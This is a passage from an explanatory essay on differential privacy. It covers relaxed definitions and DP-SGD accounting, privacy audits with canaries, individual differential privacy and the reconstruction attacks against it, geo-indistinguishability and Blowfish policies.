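These weaker guarantees are still immune to post-processing. They also still compose, and the bound on total privacy loss grows more slowly with the number of releases. When a data holder publishes several results, their values of ρ add up, and so do Rényi guarantees at the same α. Because the converted ε depends mainly on √ρ, a hundred similar releases have an ε roughly ten times that of one release, as long as the total ρ is small. Under the (ε, δ) definition, the data holder can add the ε's and the δ's. A result called advanced composition gives a tighter bound for many releases, with ε similarly growing roughly as the square root of their number.

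Protection for groups weakens more. Applying the (ε, δ) inequality once for each person in a group of c people gives cε, as before, but it multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((c−1)ε). At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a family of five has ε = 5 and δ ≈ 0.00009. For 15 people, δ exceeds 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Gaussian noise protects groups better than this general bound implies. A group of c people can move the counts c times as far as one person can, which multiplies ρ by c², so the family of five in the health survey gets ε ≈ 5.3 with δ still at 10⁻⁶.

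The strictest defenders of differential privacy accept these relaxations, and some of them are the inventors. Dwork helped to introduce both (ε, δ)-differential privacy and the first version of concentrated differential privacy. Thomas Steinke, who with Ullman warned against protecting only the average person, devised zCDP with Mark Bun. Their position is consistent. The arguments against weaker definitions were that nobody can list what attackers know, and that noise fitted to the data reveals the data. Here the chance of failure comes only from the procedure's own random noise, whose distribution the data holder chose and can calculate. (Random differential privacy, by contrast, allows failures on unlikely datasets.)

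### Training a model

DP-SGD is a version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. At each step, ordinary training computes a gradient for every example in a small batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that indicates how to change the parameters to fit that example better. Training then moves the parameters along the average. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

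1. **Sample.** Include each training example in the batch independently, with probability q.
2. **Clip.** Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, so that no example can move the sum by more than C.
3. **Add noise.** Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, divide by the expected batch size, and update the model.
4. **Account.** After T steps, add up the privacy cost and convert it to ε and δ.

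Pure differential privacy would be impractical for training a large model. With a million parameters, a gradient of length C can have entries whose absolute values add up to 1,000 × C, and Laplace noise would have to be scaled to that sum. Training also takes thousands of steps, each of which uses some of the privacy budget.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard bound under which the total Rényi divergence after T steps is at most T × 2q²α/σ², provided q is below 1/5, σ is above 4 and α is not too large (the paper prints σ without the square). For training on 60,000 images with q = 0.01, σ = 5 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.08α, which converts to ε of about 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If every image were used in every step, ε would be nearly 300. If images were sampled but a separate ε were computed for each step and these were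 added up, the total would still be well over 100.

The proof relies on the random sampling in step 1. Modi and colleagues note that developers commonly shuffle the data and go through it in fixed batches, which is faster, but report the ε calculated for independent sampling. That ε is only a heuristic for training on shuffled batches.

Before these accounting methods, the total ε could be absurdly large. Jayaraman and Evans list one early deep-learning system with ε = 369,200 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues reached ε = 2 on the same dataset with DP-SGD and an early form of Rényi accounting.

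### Does a smaller ε mean less leakage?

Jayaraman and Evans tested whether the better totals had a drawback. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on CIFAR-100, which has images of 100 kinds of object, and Purchase-100, which has customers' shopping records. Each model learned from 10,000 records, with noise set by one of four accounting methods, ε between 0.01 and 1,000, and δ = 10⁻⁵. They then ran attacks that guess whether a record was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model's error on it is unusually low.

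The table gives their results for logistic regression on CIFAR-100. "Accuracy lost" is relative to the model without privacy protection, and "members exposed" assumes an attacker who accepts a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Accounting method | Accuracy lost at ε = 10 | Members exposed at ε = 10 | ε at which about half the accuracy is lost | Members exposed at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 90% | 0 | 100 | 152 |
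| Advanced composition | 87% | 0 | 100 | 138 |
| zCDP | 47% | 137 | 10 | 137 |
| Rényi | 9% | 329 | 1 | 122 |

At the same ε, the relaxed methods leaked more, and Jayaraman and Evans concluded that privacy always requires giving something up. But the last two columns suggest a milder reading, that better accounting didn't itself make a given amount of noise less protective. Models that had lost about half their accuracy exposed similar numbers of people whichever method set the noise, although ε ranged from 1 to 100. Better accounting justified a smaller ε for the same noise, and developers who then reduced the noise to return to the old ε lost the protection the extra noise had provided.

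The counts are useful only for comparison, because an attacker picking people at random would name about 500 of the 10,000 members at that false alarm rate. A clearer measure, available for the neural networks trained on CIFAR-100, is the share of members the attacker flagged minus the share of non-members flagged. At ε = 1,000, one attack scored 0.28 with Rényi accounting, 0.22 with zCDP and 0.03 with simple addition.

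The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the training sets were small and the unprotected neural network on CIFAR-100 classified every training image correctly but only 17% of new ones. Still, the attacks did far worse against the protected networks than against the unprotected one, even at ε = 1,000, where the proven guarantee is practically meaningless. Later work has tried to measure this gap between the proven protection and the protection seen against attacks.

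### Proven and measured leakage

An audit measures leakage by planting test records, known as canaries, in the training data. The auditor trains models with and without a canary and tries to tell them apart. Differential privacy limits the rate of correct detections to at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. So an auditor who detects a canary 20% of the time with 1% false alarms has shown that ε is at least about 3 (ln 20). The true ε lies between this lower limit and the upper limit given by the privacy proof.

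The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step. Auditors with that access can measure an ε close to the proven value, so the proven value is at most slightly too high for such an attacker. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, gave their auditor this access, planted many canaries in a single training run on CIFAR-10 (a simpler image dataset), and measured ε ≈ 6.7 where the proven value was 8. Two earlier methods found only 4.7 and 3.3.

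Most real attackers see only the finished model, and Annamalai and colleagues found that audits with the same limited access still gave values far from the proven ones. Modi and colleagues tested models with a proven ε of 10 and measured values between 0.47 and 3.46 using three kinds of canary. *Empirical Privacy Variance*, a 2025 study, reports a similar gap for a small GPT-2 language model with a proven ε of 4 or 8. The measured values were mostly above 1 after full fine-tuning, but not always when training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

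These low numbers are hard to interpret. Modi and colleagues added a filter that regularly drops the most unusual training examples, and showed that the proven ε stays at 10. The measured values fell to between 0 and 0.69, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. They acknowledge that either the filtered models leak less than the theory predicts or the audits miss some of the leakage. Canaries are unusual by design, which makes them easier for the filter to catch.

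The strength of the canaries matters just as much. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a Google language model with a billion parameters on the Enron company's emails, with very little noise. They state leakage as μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1 that an attacker has to tell apart. At μ = 1.35, the attacker can catch 75% of members with 25% false alarms. The proven upper limit on μ was about 13,000, or 572 if each example took part in only five steps. Audits with older kinds of canary all measured a μ of 1.35 or less and would have missed the problem. Only audits with the team's own canaries, which a language model wrote at a setting that produces unusual text, measured more.

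The number of canaries also limits how much privacy loss an audit can report. With 3,000 planted canaries and 3,000 others for comparison, this audit could not have reported a μ above 7.17 even if it had identified every canary correctly. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that better canaries help less consistently near ε = 1, where the noise hides most of what a model memorised. A developer who releases only the finished model therefore probably has more protection than the proven ε suggests, but no audit can establish how much more.

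Implementations can also leak more than their claimed guarantee allows. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, measured such excess leakage when they audited single training steps in four published implementations, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library. They attribute it to the division by batch size, which the usual proof leaves out. Dividing by a fixed public number would be harmless post-processing, but if the divisor depends on how many records the dataset contains, adding one person slightly changes the scale of the noise in every coordinate. An attacker can detect that change more easily in a model with many parameters. The audits used small datasets, where one record changes the divisor most, so the size of the effect in large training runs is less certain. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance.

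## Can protection be fitted to the actual dataset?

Even if a data holder accepts a small chance of failure, the noise still has to cover every dataset the holder might have had. Individual differential privacy (iDP) considers only the dataset they do have. Soria-Comas and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for a data holder who answers questions about a dataset D. A procedure M satisfies ε-iDP if, for every neighbour D′ of D and every set S of possible outputs,

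e^(−ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Differential privacy requires this for every pair of neighbouring datasets, not only for pairs that include D.

The argument for iDP starts with someone who is deciding whether to hand over her data and wants to know that the published answers will be about the same whatever her record says. Since the holder will only ever answer from D, it seems enough to compare D only with datasets that differ from it in one record. Soria-Comas and colleagues conclude that iDP gives individuals everything differential privacy was meant to give them. Unlike k-anonymity, iDP also composes.

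### Local and smooth sensitivity

Suppose five people each have a record of 0 or 1, and the holder wants to publish the median. In the dataset {0, 0, 0, 0, 1} the median is 0, and it stays 0 whichever single record changes. The local sensitivity is therefore 0, and iDP lets the holder publish the median exactly. In {0, 0, 0, 1, 1} the median is also 0, but changing one 0 to a 1 would make it 1. Here the local sensitivity is 1, and the holder has to add noise. Laplace noise satisfies iDP if its scale is the local sensitivity divided by ε, whereas differential privacy requires the global sensitivity instead.

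But these two datasets are neighbours, and treating them differently exposes the person whose record differs, whatever the value of ε. Suppose an attacker knows that four of the records are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and wants to find out Alice's. If the holder publishes exactly 0, Alice's record is 0. If the holder publishes 0.83, the holder must have added noise, so Alice's record is 1.

Both answers still satisfy iDP, because the definition compares the outputs of *one* procedure on D and on D′. "Publish the exact median" outputs 0 on both datasets, so it passes. The comparison does not account for the fact that the holder would have used a different procedure if Alice's record had been 1.

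Smooth sensitivity, which dates from 2007, fixes this by letting the noise change only gradually from one dataset to the next. It is defined as

S(D) = max over all datasets y of LS(y) × e^(−β × d(D, y)),

where LS(y) is the local sensitivity at y, d(D, y) is the number of records in which D and y differ, and β is a constant that depends on ε and the type of noise. The smooth sensitivity of the median is 1 for {0, 0, 0, 1, 1} and e^(−β) for {0, 0, 0, 0, 1}. Neighbours never differ by more than a factor of e^β, so a suitable type of noise can hide which of them is real. The result satisfies full differential privacy.

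Soria-Comas and colleagues also give the example of 99 people, 90 of whom have a 1 and the rest a 0. No single person can change the median, yet differential privacy requires noise because the data holder might have had a dataset with 49 zeros and 50 ones, where one person could change it. But that dataset is 40 records away, so the smooth sensitivity is only e^(−40β). At β = 1/2, that is about two billionths, and the noise would almost never reach the third decimal place.

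iDP also gives up the guarantee for groups. That guarantee relies on changing the records one at a time and multiplying the factors. Under iDP the noise for the intermediate dataset would come from a different procedure, so the two inequalities don't connect. The holder of {0, 0, 0, 0, 1} publishes an exact 0 even though changing two people's records could make it 1.

Soria-Comas and colleagues accept this loss of protection for groups, because learning about groups is usually the purpose of statistics. They also offer a version with separate limits for datasets that differ in one record, two records and so on. But according to Protivash and colleagues, protection for groups is what stops attackers from reconstructing whole datasets under relaxations such as (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

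### How much accuracy iDP gains

For the median, Soria-Comas and colleagues compared Laplace noise under iDP with two mechanisms that satisfy differential privacy through smooth sensitivity. Those two mechanisms need heavy-tailed noise with density proportional to 1/(1 + |x|^γ). The comparison sets ε, the local sensitivity and the smooth sensitivity all to 1, which favours the smooth-sensitivity mechanisms because smooth sensitivity is never smaller than local sensitivity. The first three rows of the table give the published results, and the other rows give calculations to check whether differential privacy could have done better.

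| Procedure | Guarantee | Range containing 95% of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, local sensitivity | iDP | ±3 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, γ = 3 | Differential privacy | ±34.2 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, γ = 2 | Differential privacy | ±101.7 |
| γ = 3, with no more noise than ε = 1 needs | Differential privacy | about ±14 |
| γ = 2, with no more noise than ε = 1 needs | Differential privacy | about ±25 |
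| Exponential mechanism, values spaced 1 apart | Differential privacy | about ±6 |

The published comparison used more noise than necessary. At γ = 2 the mechanism multiplies the noise by 8. One person's data can then shift the noise curve by at most an eighth of its width, which adds at most 0.125 to the privacy loss, and stretch it by a factor of at most e^(1/2), which adds at most 0.5. The mechanism therefore satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.625. Multiplying the noise by 2 would have been enough for ε = 1.

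The comparison also covers only methods that add noise to the true answer, so it leaves out the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar had introduced in 2007. To publish a median, this mechanism scores each possible value by the number of records that would have to change for that value to become the median. It then picks a value at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score / 2). One person can change any score by at most 1, so the mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy.

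At the firm with 1,001 employees, where one record can move the median salary by 20, iDP's error is at most about 60 in 95% of cases. The exponential mechanism's comparable figure is about 120 if salaries near the middle are about 20 apart. Both errors are tiny compared with the median of about 50,000.

The gain from iDP is much larger in small datasets. Suppose the firm had only 11 employees, with salaries spread evenly from 30,000 to 80,000. The exponential mechanism would pick a value outside that range about three times in four. This is because the possible salaries go up to 1,000,000, and changing only six records could make even the least suitable value the median. Under iDP, the answer would be within about 15,000 of the true median in 95% of cases.

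For simple counts, iDP has no advantage over standard differential privacy. One person can change the number of diabetics by 1 in practically any dataset, so the local and global sensitivities are the same.

### Publishing a file of records

Differential privacy loses the most accuracy in microdata. Soria-Comas, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy*, apply iDP to such files by way of microaggregation, a technique from official statistics that replaces similar values with their average. Their method treats each attribute separately:

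1. **Cluster.** Sort the values and divide them into clusters of at least k neighbouring values.
2. **Replace the extremes.** In each cluster, change the smallest value to the second smallest and the largest to the second largest.
3. **Average.** Replace every value with the average of its cluster.
4. **Add noise.** Draw Laplace noise once per cluster, scaled to how much one record could change that cluster's average, and add it to every copy of the average.

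For example, a cluster might contain incomes of 30,000, 31,000, 32,000, 33,000 and 34,000. Step 2 changes these to 31,000, 31,000, 32,000, 33,000 and 33,000, which average 32,000. If the person earning 30,000 had earned far more and stayed in the cluster, the average would have risen by 1,000, because step 2 would have cut the new income to 34,000. The noise therefore has a scale of 1,000 if this attribute gets a budget of ε = 1. Without step 2, a new income of up to 1,000,000 would have counted in full, and the scale would have been 194,000.

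Soria-Comas and colleagues tested this on 1,080 records from a 1995 US Census Bureau survey, with attributes such as income and taxes, and on the chemical properties of 4,898 white wines. They measured the squared distance between original and altered records at ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Adding plain Laplace noise for differential privacy made the files nearly random at all three settings. Clustering the records first reduced the error, and the iDP method reduced it by several more orders of magnitude. At ε = 0.01, its error was about the same as clustering with differential privacy gave at ε = 1. The iDP method worked best with clusters of 5 to 15 records, while the other clustering methods needed much larger ones.

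They also trained classifiers on altered records and tested them on original ones. For the census data, the classifiers predicted whether someone's business or farm earnings exceeded 30,000. The scores, from the 2023 preprint, combine the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The table compares the best results with those of a classifier trained on the original data.

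| ε | iDP, with extremes replaced | iDP, without replacing extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 5% worse |
| 0.1 | 3% worse | 10% worse |
| 0.01 | 10% worse | 20% worse |

On the wine data, the full method matched the original data at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, and slightly beat it for some cluster sizes. Soria-Comas and colleagues suggest that a little noise can help a classifier. The files were clearly useful, but the tests didn't include a classifier trained on differentially private data, and nobody attacked the files to see what they revealed.

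The proof behind step 4 wrongly assumes that a person whose income changes stays in the same cluster. The clusters are formed from sorted values, so someone whose income rises from 30,000 to 900,000 moves to a cluster near the top. Every cluster in between loses its lowest value and gains the lowest value of the cluster above. If incomes are evenly spaced, each of these clusters' averages moves by exactly the amount its noise was meant to hide, so each cluster uses the attribute's full budget. With 1,080 records in clusters of five, there are 216 clusters, and one person could use up to 216 times the stated budget.

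An earlier version of the method, for ordinary differential privacy, doesn't have this problem. *Utility-Preserving Differentially Private Data Releases Via Individual Ranking Microaggregation* (Sánchez, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) considers a record that moves to another cluster and shows that the changes in all the averages add up to at most the attribute's full range divided by k. It scales the noise in every cluster to that total, so one ε covers all the averages. The argument no longer works for the iDP version, because that version scales the noise to the much narrower range of each cluster.

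Treating the clusters as a fixed part of the procedure could repair the newer proof. iDP allows this because the holder may choose the procedure after looking at the data. But iDP then doesn't protect the choice of clusters. Suppose an attacker knows which row is Alice's and thinks her income is equally likely to be 30,000 or 900,000. Her row lists an income of 32,400. If she earned 900,000, the holder would have put her in a cluster of top earners, so the attacker can be almost certain that she earns 30,000. Differential privacy at ε = 1 would have kept the attacker's belief below 73.1%.

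Soria-Comas and colleagues argue that their files are at least as safe as files protected by microaggregation alone, which hides each person in a group. But microaggregation gives weak protection when it clusters each attribute separately, because two people in the same income cluster may be in different tax clusters. Sánchez and colleagues themselves wrote in 2015 that this kind of microaggregation leaves an unacceptably high risk of disclosure.

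### How the noise reveals the data

Researchers had long known that local sensitivity could leak information, but many thought the danger came from publishing it. In 2022, a group of economists and statisticians who wanted the US Census Bureau to stop using differential privacy wrote that noise based on local sensitivity "may be sensible". The same year, Protivash and colleagues showed that attackers can work out the local sensitivity from the answers and use it to reconstruct the dataset.

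In their attack, the attacker asks whether more than b people have some property. The true answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Changing one record can alter the answer only if b or b + 1 people have the property. The holder adds noise in those cases and otherwise gives the exact answer.

Suppose six people have incomes of 5, 8, 15, 16, 17 and 18 thousand, and an attacker wants to know how many earn at least 1,000 but less than 10,000. The attacker uses ε = 10⁻¹⁰ for each question.

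1. Do more than 3 people earn that much? The answer is exactly 0. Even one more person in the range wouldn't have made it a yes, so the count is at most 2.
2. Do more than 2? The answer is 9,450,462,192.89. This is obviously noise, so the count must be 2 or 3.

The count is therefore exactly 2. The attacker can find every income to the cent by splitting the range into smaller and smaller pieces. The attacker can then ask about a second attribute among people with each income, and continue until the records are complete. A smaller ε makes the noise larger and therefore easier to recognise, so it doesn't help the victims.

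Protivash and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 45,211 bank customers with 17 attributes each. They reconstructed the whole dataset with about 5.4 million questions, at a total ε of about 0.0005. Under differential privacy, answers with a total ε that small would reveal almost nothing about any customer. Without any protection, the reconstruction would have taken 5.2 million questions, so iDP increased the number needed by only 4%. Attacks on individuals took far fewer questions. Two were enough to find out whether someone with a unique combination of known attributes was in the data, and about 30 revealed that person's bank balance.

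The obvious repairs also fail. If the holder rounds every answer to 0 or 1, the attacker can still tell whether the answers are noisy by asking the same question 15 times. Exact answers always agree, while noisy ones almost never all do.

If the holder instead adds 1 to the local sensitivity so that there is always noise, the noise scale is either 1/ε or 2/ε, depending on the data. The attacker can split the budget over many repetitions of one question and measure how widely the answers vary. In two million simulated trials, the attacker identified the noise scale correctly 80% of the time with 10 repetitions, 98.8% with 100 and every time with 1,000. The success rate doesn't depend on ε, because a smaller ε increases both possible noise scales in the same proportion.

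The group version of iDP also fails whenever the dataset has at least twice as many records as the protected group. iDP satisfies composition, so the attacker's total ε is correct under its rules, but a small total doesn't limit what the attacker learns.

### What the definition permits

Protivash and colleagues then prove a more general result that doesn't depend on these questions or on Laplace noise. They split the holder's work into two steps, looking at some fact about the data and then using that fact to choose a procedure. A definition like iDP applies only to the chosen procedure, not to how the holder chose it.

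Suppose the holder looks at the whole dataset and then chooses the procedure "ignore the input and print the following text", where the text is the dataset itself. The output is the same for every input, so the procedure satisfies iDP at every ε, including 0. Definitions like this allow a holder to publish any information used to choose the procedure. If the choice may not depend on the data at all, and the definition must still hold for every possible dataset, the result is ordinary differential privacy.

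No sensible data holder would choose that procedure, and the inventors of iDP didn't intend it. But the weakness in the definition can also affect methods people actually use, since the attack on the bank data used the noise mechanism that the inventors had recommended. They also never stated a rule for which facts the holder may use, and any such rule would have to exclude most of the information that gives iDP its accuracy.

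The same problem affects bootstrap differential privacy, which Christine O'Keefe and Anne-Sophie Charest proposed in 2019. It compares all pairs of neighbouring datasets that consist only of records found in the actual data, in any number of copies. If the highest salary in a firm is 80,000, the noise doesn't need to cover a salary of 1,000,000. This definition can hide how many times a record occurs, but not that it occurs. In a detailed file where every record is unique, revealing which records occur reveals the whole file. An attacker can ask whether anyone in the data fits a certain description. A noisy answer means that some people do and some don't, while an exact 0 means that nobody does. O'Keefe and Charest had acknowledged that their definition allows this leak, and Protivash and colleagues showed that the recommended mechanism produces it.

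A file published once is harder to attack than a system that answers millions of questions, because readers can't choose the questions or repeat them. The method for microdata draws noise only once per cluster, so nobody can measure its spread by asking again, and the attack on the bank data would not work. But the general result still applies, so a claim such as "this file satisfies iDP at ε = 0.01" doesn't show how safe the file is, because the unaltered original could satisfy it too. Any protection comes from the averaging and the actual amount of noise, and the holder would have to test how well they protect people, as with any heuristic method.

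The inventors of iDP do not seem to have published a reply to the attack. Their 2023 preprint doesn't cite it, and the 2025 journal version still says that iDP protects individuals as well as differential privacy does. *Privacy- & Utility-Preserving Data Releases over Fragmented Data*, also from 2025, extends the method to data split among several owners and again describes the guarantees for individuals as strong.

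### The Opportunity Atlas

A data holder can also fit the noise to the data while using much less information about it. In *A Practical Method to Reduce Privacy Loss When Disclosing Statistics*, Chetty and Friedman (2019) describe how they did this for the Opportunity Atlas, which shows how children who grew up in each US census tract (a small neighbourhood) fared as adults. They developed the method with Harvard researchers and Census Bureau staff.

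The estimate published for each tract is the predicted adult income rank of children whose parents were at the 25th percentile. It comes from a straight line fitted to the income ranks of parents and their children in that tract. The global sensitivity of this prediction is infinite. If all the parents in a tract had almost the same income, one additional family could tilt the line by any amount, so no finite amount of noise would be enough.

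Local sensitivity is finite. In an illustrative tract with 20 children, the predicted rank is 0.212. Adding a child from the poorest family who reaches the top rank would change the prediction most, raising it to 0.349, so the local sensitivity is 0.137.

Chetty and Friedman don't use each tract's own figure, because it could reveal something about the families there. They multiply each tract's local sensitivity by its number of children, N, and take the largest result among all the tracts in a state. This number, χ, sets the noise for every tract, with standard deviation

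√2 × χ / (ε × N).

They calculated χ separately for each combination of state, gender and race, and set ε to 8 after discussing the trade-off with the Census Bureau. To reduce χ, they used income ranks instead of dollars and limited the most extreme values in each tract. The noise was smaller than the sampling error in the estimates.

They state that the method has no formal guarantee, since they publish χ without noise. The general result about iDP explains why this method should leak much less than iDP. The holder chooses the noise using χ and the size of each tract, not the full data. Someone's record can still affect everyone's noise by changing χ, but it can't give a tract its own recognisable noise level, which the attack on iDP needs.

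Chetty and Friedman consider the risk from χ negligible because they calculate χ from a large population. But they acknowledge that publishing the highest income in a state could identify someone, however many people live there. The large population is similarly less reassuring for χ, which is also a maximum and is determined by a single unusual tract.

The choice of noise is another weakness. Chetty and Friedman used normally distributed noise, which makes later statistical analysis easier, with the same standard deviation as Laplace noise at ε = 8. But normal noise doesn't keep the privacy loss below 8, and for a person who can shift an estimate by the full χ/N, the loss averages 16. Most people can shift their tract's estimate by less, so their loss is smaller. Even a true limit of 8 would let an attacker go from even odds to 99.97% certainty.

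Social scientists usually take a different approach and leave out results based on few cases. This puts no limit on privacy loss, because someone can still subtract one published average from another. It can also distort the findings. In the Atlas, black women from low-income families were more likely to have had a teenage birth if they grew up in tracts with more single parents, even where poverty was low. Each additional percentage point of single parents was associated with a rise of 0.136 percentage points in the teenage birth rate. When Chetty and Friedman left out tracts with one to four teenage births, as agencies commonly do, the relationship disappeared.

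## Can protection be limited to certain facts about people?

Several definitions keep the form of differential privacy but hide only some facts about each person. Unlike iDP, they cover every possible dataset, so the amount of noise reveals nothing about the real dataset. But someone has to decide in advance which facts to hide, and the rest get weaker protection or none.

### Protection that weakens with distance

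Suppose someone in a Paris café wants her phone to find nearby restaurants without telling the service exactly where she is. Ordinary differential privacy is useless here because the whole dataset is one person's location, so the phone's message would have to look almost the same whether she was in Paris or London.

Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, let the protection weaken with distance instead. A procedure M satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for all locations x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

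Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d(x, x′) is the straight-line distance between the two locations. The same formula with other kinds of distance gives a family of definitions called metric differential privacy. Ordinary differential privacy belongs to it, with the distance between two datasets being the number of people whose records differ.

Here ε is a rate per unit of distance. A value of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre, so a published ε can't be interpreted without its unit. Andrés and colleagues use ε = ln 4 per 200 metres, so moving the user by 200 metres makes any output at most four times as likely. The table shows the effect on an attacker who initially thinks the user is equally likely to be in either of two places.

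| Distance between the two places | Highest belief after one report |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 58.6% |
| 100 m | 66.7% |
| 200 m | 80% |
| 400 m | 94.1% |
| 1 km | 99.9% |

To achieve this, the phone reports a random point instead of the true location. The point's probability density is (ε²/2π) × e^(−ε × d), where d is now its distance from the user. The phone can pick a direction uniformly at random and draw the distance from a gamma distribution with mean 2/ε. In the example, ε is 1.386/200, or about 0.0069 per metre, so the reported point is on average about 289 metres from the user. It is within 390 metres 75% of the time and within 690 metres 95% of the time.

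If she wants every restaurant within 300 metres, the phone can request those within 990 metres of the reported point and discard the ones she doesn't need. This works 95% of the time, and for restaurants in Paris the extra download was about 318 kilobytes. The phone has to fix the 990 metres in advance, because if it enlarged the circle whenever the random point fell far from her, the circle's size would reveal information about her location.

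Repeated use is a bigger problem, because a user who sends n reports is protected only at n × ε. Someone who sends 100 reports from home gives the service 100 random points centred on the same address, and the average of those points would typically be about 35 metres from the home.

The user or the app's developer chooses the distance that matters, and the right choice depends on the place. A circle with a radius of 200 metres contains hundreds of homes in central Paris, but perhaps only one in the countryside. Protection also depends on what the attacker already knows. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that someone is at an airport but not which one. Any reported location accurate enough to find a local restaurant then reveals the airport.

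### Choosing which values to hide

*Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2013) lets the data holder draw a policy graph. Each possible value of a record is a point in the graph, and a line joins any two values that attackers must not be able to tell apart. Two datasets are neighbours only if they differ in one record and a line joins that record's two values. Joining every pair of values gives ordinary differential privacy.

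If no line joins two values directly, their limit is ε times the number of steps on the shortest path between them. If there is no path, the guarantee doesn't limit how easily someone can tell them apart. He and colleagues warn that a graph chosen by looking at the data might itself leak information, the same weakness that undermined iDP.

Suppose a data holder wants to publish how many people are aged 1 or under, how many are 2 or under, and so on up to 100. Changing someone's age from 1 to 100 changes every count except the last, so the global sensitivity is 99. If the policy joins only adjacent ages, moving someone to an adjacent age changes one count by 1, so the sensitivity falls to 1. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise on each count falls from 140 to 1.4. A reader can then estimate the number of people in their thirties by subtracting the count for 29 or under from the count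 for 39 or under. The typical error of this estimate is 2.

The fall from 99 to 1 exaggerates the gain, because the data holder can answer such questions without publishing cumulative counts. Under ordinary differential privacy, the holder could publish a noisy count for each age and let readers add them up. The typical error would be about 9 for the number of people in their thirties and about 20 for a range of 50 ages, which is the worst case.

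The policy also protects much less than the ε suggests. Ages 34 and 35 are one step apart, so an attacker who starts at even odds between them can't get beyond 73.1%. But 30 and 40 are ten steps apart, which raises the ceiling to 99.995%. A holder who thinks that a ten-year difference deserves full protection has to join all ages up to ten years apart. The sensitivity is then 10, and the error for any range is again about 20. (A more elaborate method from He and colleagues adds less noise for wider policies like this one.)

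Haney, Machanavajjhala and Ding (2014), in *Design of Policy-Aware Differentially Private Algorithms*, measured the gain in accuracy on seven datasets, including personal incomes and medical expenses, with 4,096 possible values each. When the policy joined only adjacent values, the mean squared error for counts of people within a range was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than under differential privacy, so the typical error was about 10 to 30 times smaller. For plain histograms, the basic methods only halved the mean squared error. Moving a person from one bar of a histogram to another changes two bars by 1, however close together the bars are, so protecting only adjacent values allows little reduction in noise. On some datasets that consisted mostly of zeros, a differentially private method that adapts to the data was more accurate than the Blowfish methods.

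A data holder can also divide the values into groups and protect only differences within a group. For example, a policy might hide where people are within each square of a map but not which square they are in. The holder can then publish the exact number of people in every square. Whatever the value of ε, anyone who knows where everyone else is can use those numbers to work out with certainty whether Alice is in a given square. This could reveal something sensitive about her if the square contains little besides a prison or an abortion clinic.

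### A recent test on synthetic data

A policy reduces the noise needed only if the procedure responds less to small changes than to large ones. Hu, Babu and Milani (2026), in *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis*, found that a popular method of making synthetic data responds just as much to small changes. The method starts with a set of made-up candidate records. Each real record votes for the candidate most similar to it. The data holder adds noise to the totals, keeps the candidates with the most votes, and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next round. If making someone a year older changes which candidate is nearest, that person's whole vote moves to another candidate, just as it could if the person became 50 years older. This was possible in every round that Hu and colleagues checked, so the policy didn't reduce the noise needed.

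They therefore let each record split its vote, giving more to closer candidates. If the policy hides only changes up to a distance r, one person can change the totals by at most √2 × tanh(r/2τ), compared with √2 for undivided votes. A larger τ spreads the vote more evenly.

One test used five columns of a US census dataset, with a policy that protected only age differences of up to seven years. At ε ≈ 0.07 and δ = 10⁻⁵, splitting the votes cut the noise by 69% and the error in two-column tables by 33.6%. When the policy also covered income, recorded as one of two categories, almost all of the noise reduction disappeared, because changing a category is always a large change. With all five columns protected, the error was 12% higher than with undivided votes, although that difference was not statistically significant. The method also lost its advantage at larger values of ε, above about 0.16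 to 0.46 on the two real datasets.

Even in the successful case, the policy seems worse than a larger privacy budget. It left the other four columns, including income, unprotected, whereas the undivided vote satisfied full differential privacy. By Hu and colleagues' calculation, the holder could have had the same reduction in noise by keeping the undivided vote and using about ten times the budget ρ. That would have raised ε from 0.07 to about 0.22, which is still strict, and kept every column protected.

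### When other people's records reveal yours

Attackers can also learn a protected fact from records that belong to other people. In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published a "no free lunch" theorem that no method can guarantee both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data was generated.

The care home with 50 residents shows why. A count of infections is useful only if it lets readers tell an outbreak from no outbreak, or at the very least 50 cases from 0. If the infection always spreads to everyone, the true count must be 0 or 50, so any published count that lets readers tell which also reveals whether Alice is infected. A holder who wants to protect her no matter how the infection spreads therefore can't publish a useful count.

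The theorem refutes the popular claim that differential privacy protects people's secrets without any assumptions about the data. But it applies to every method, so it isn't a reason to prefer a weaker definition.

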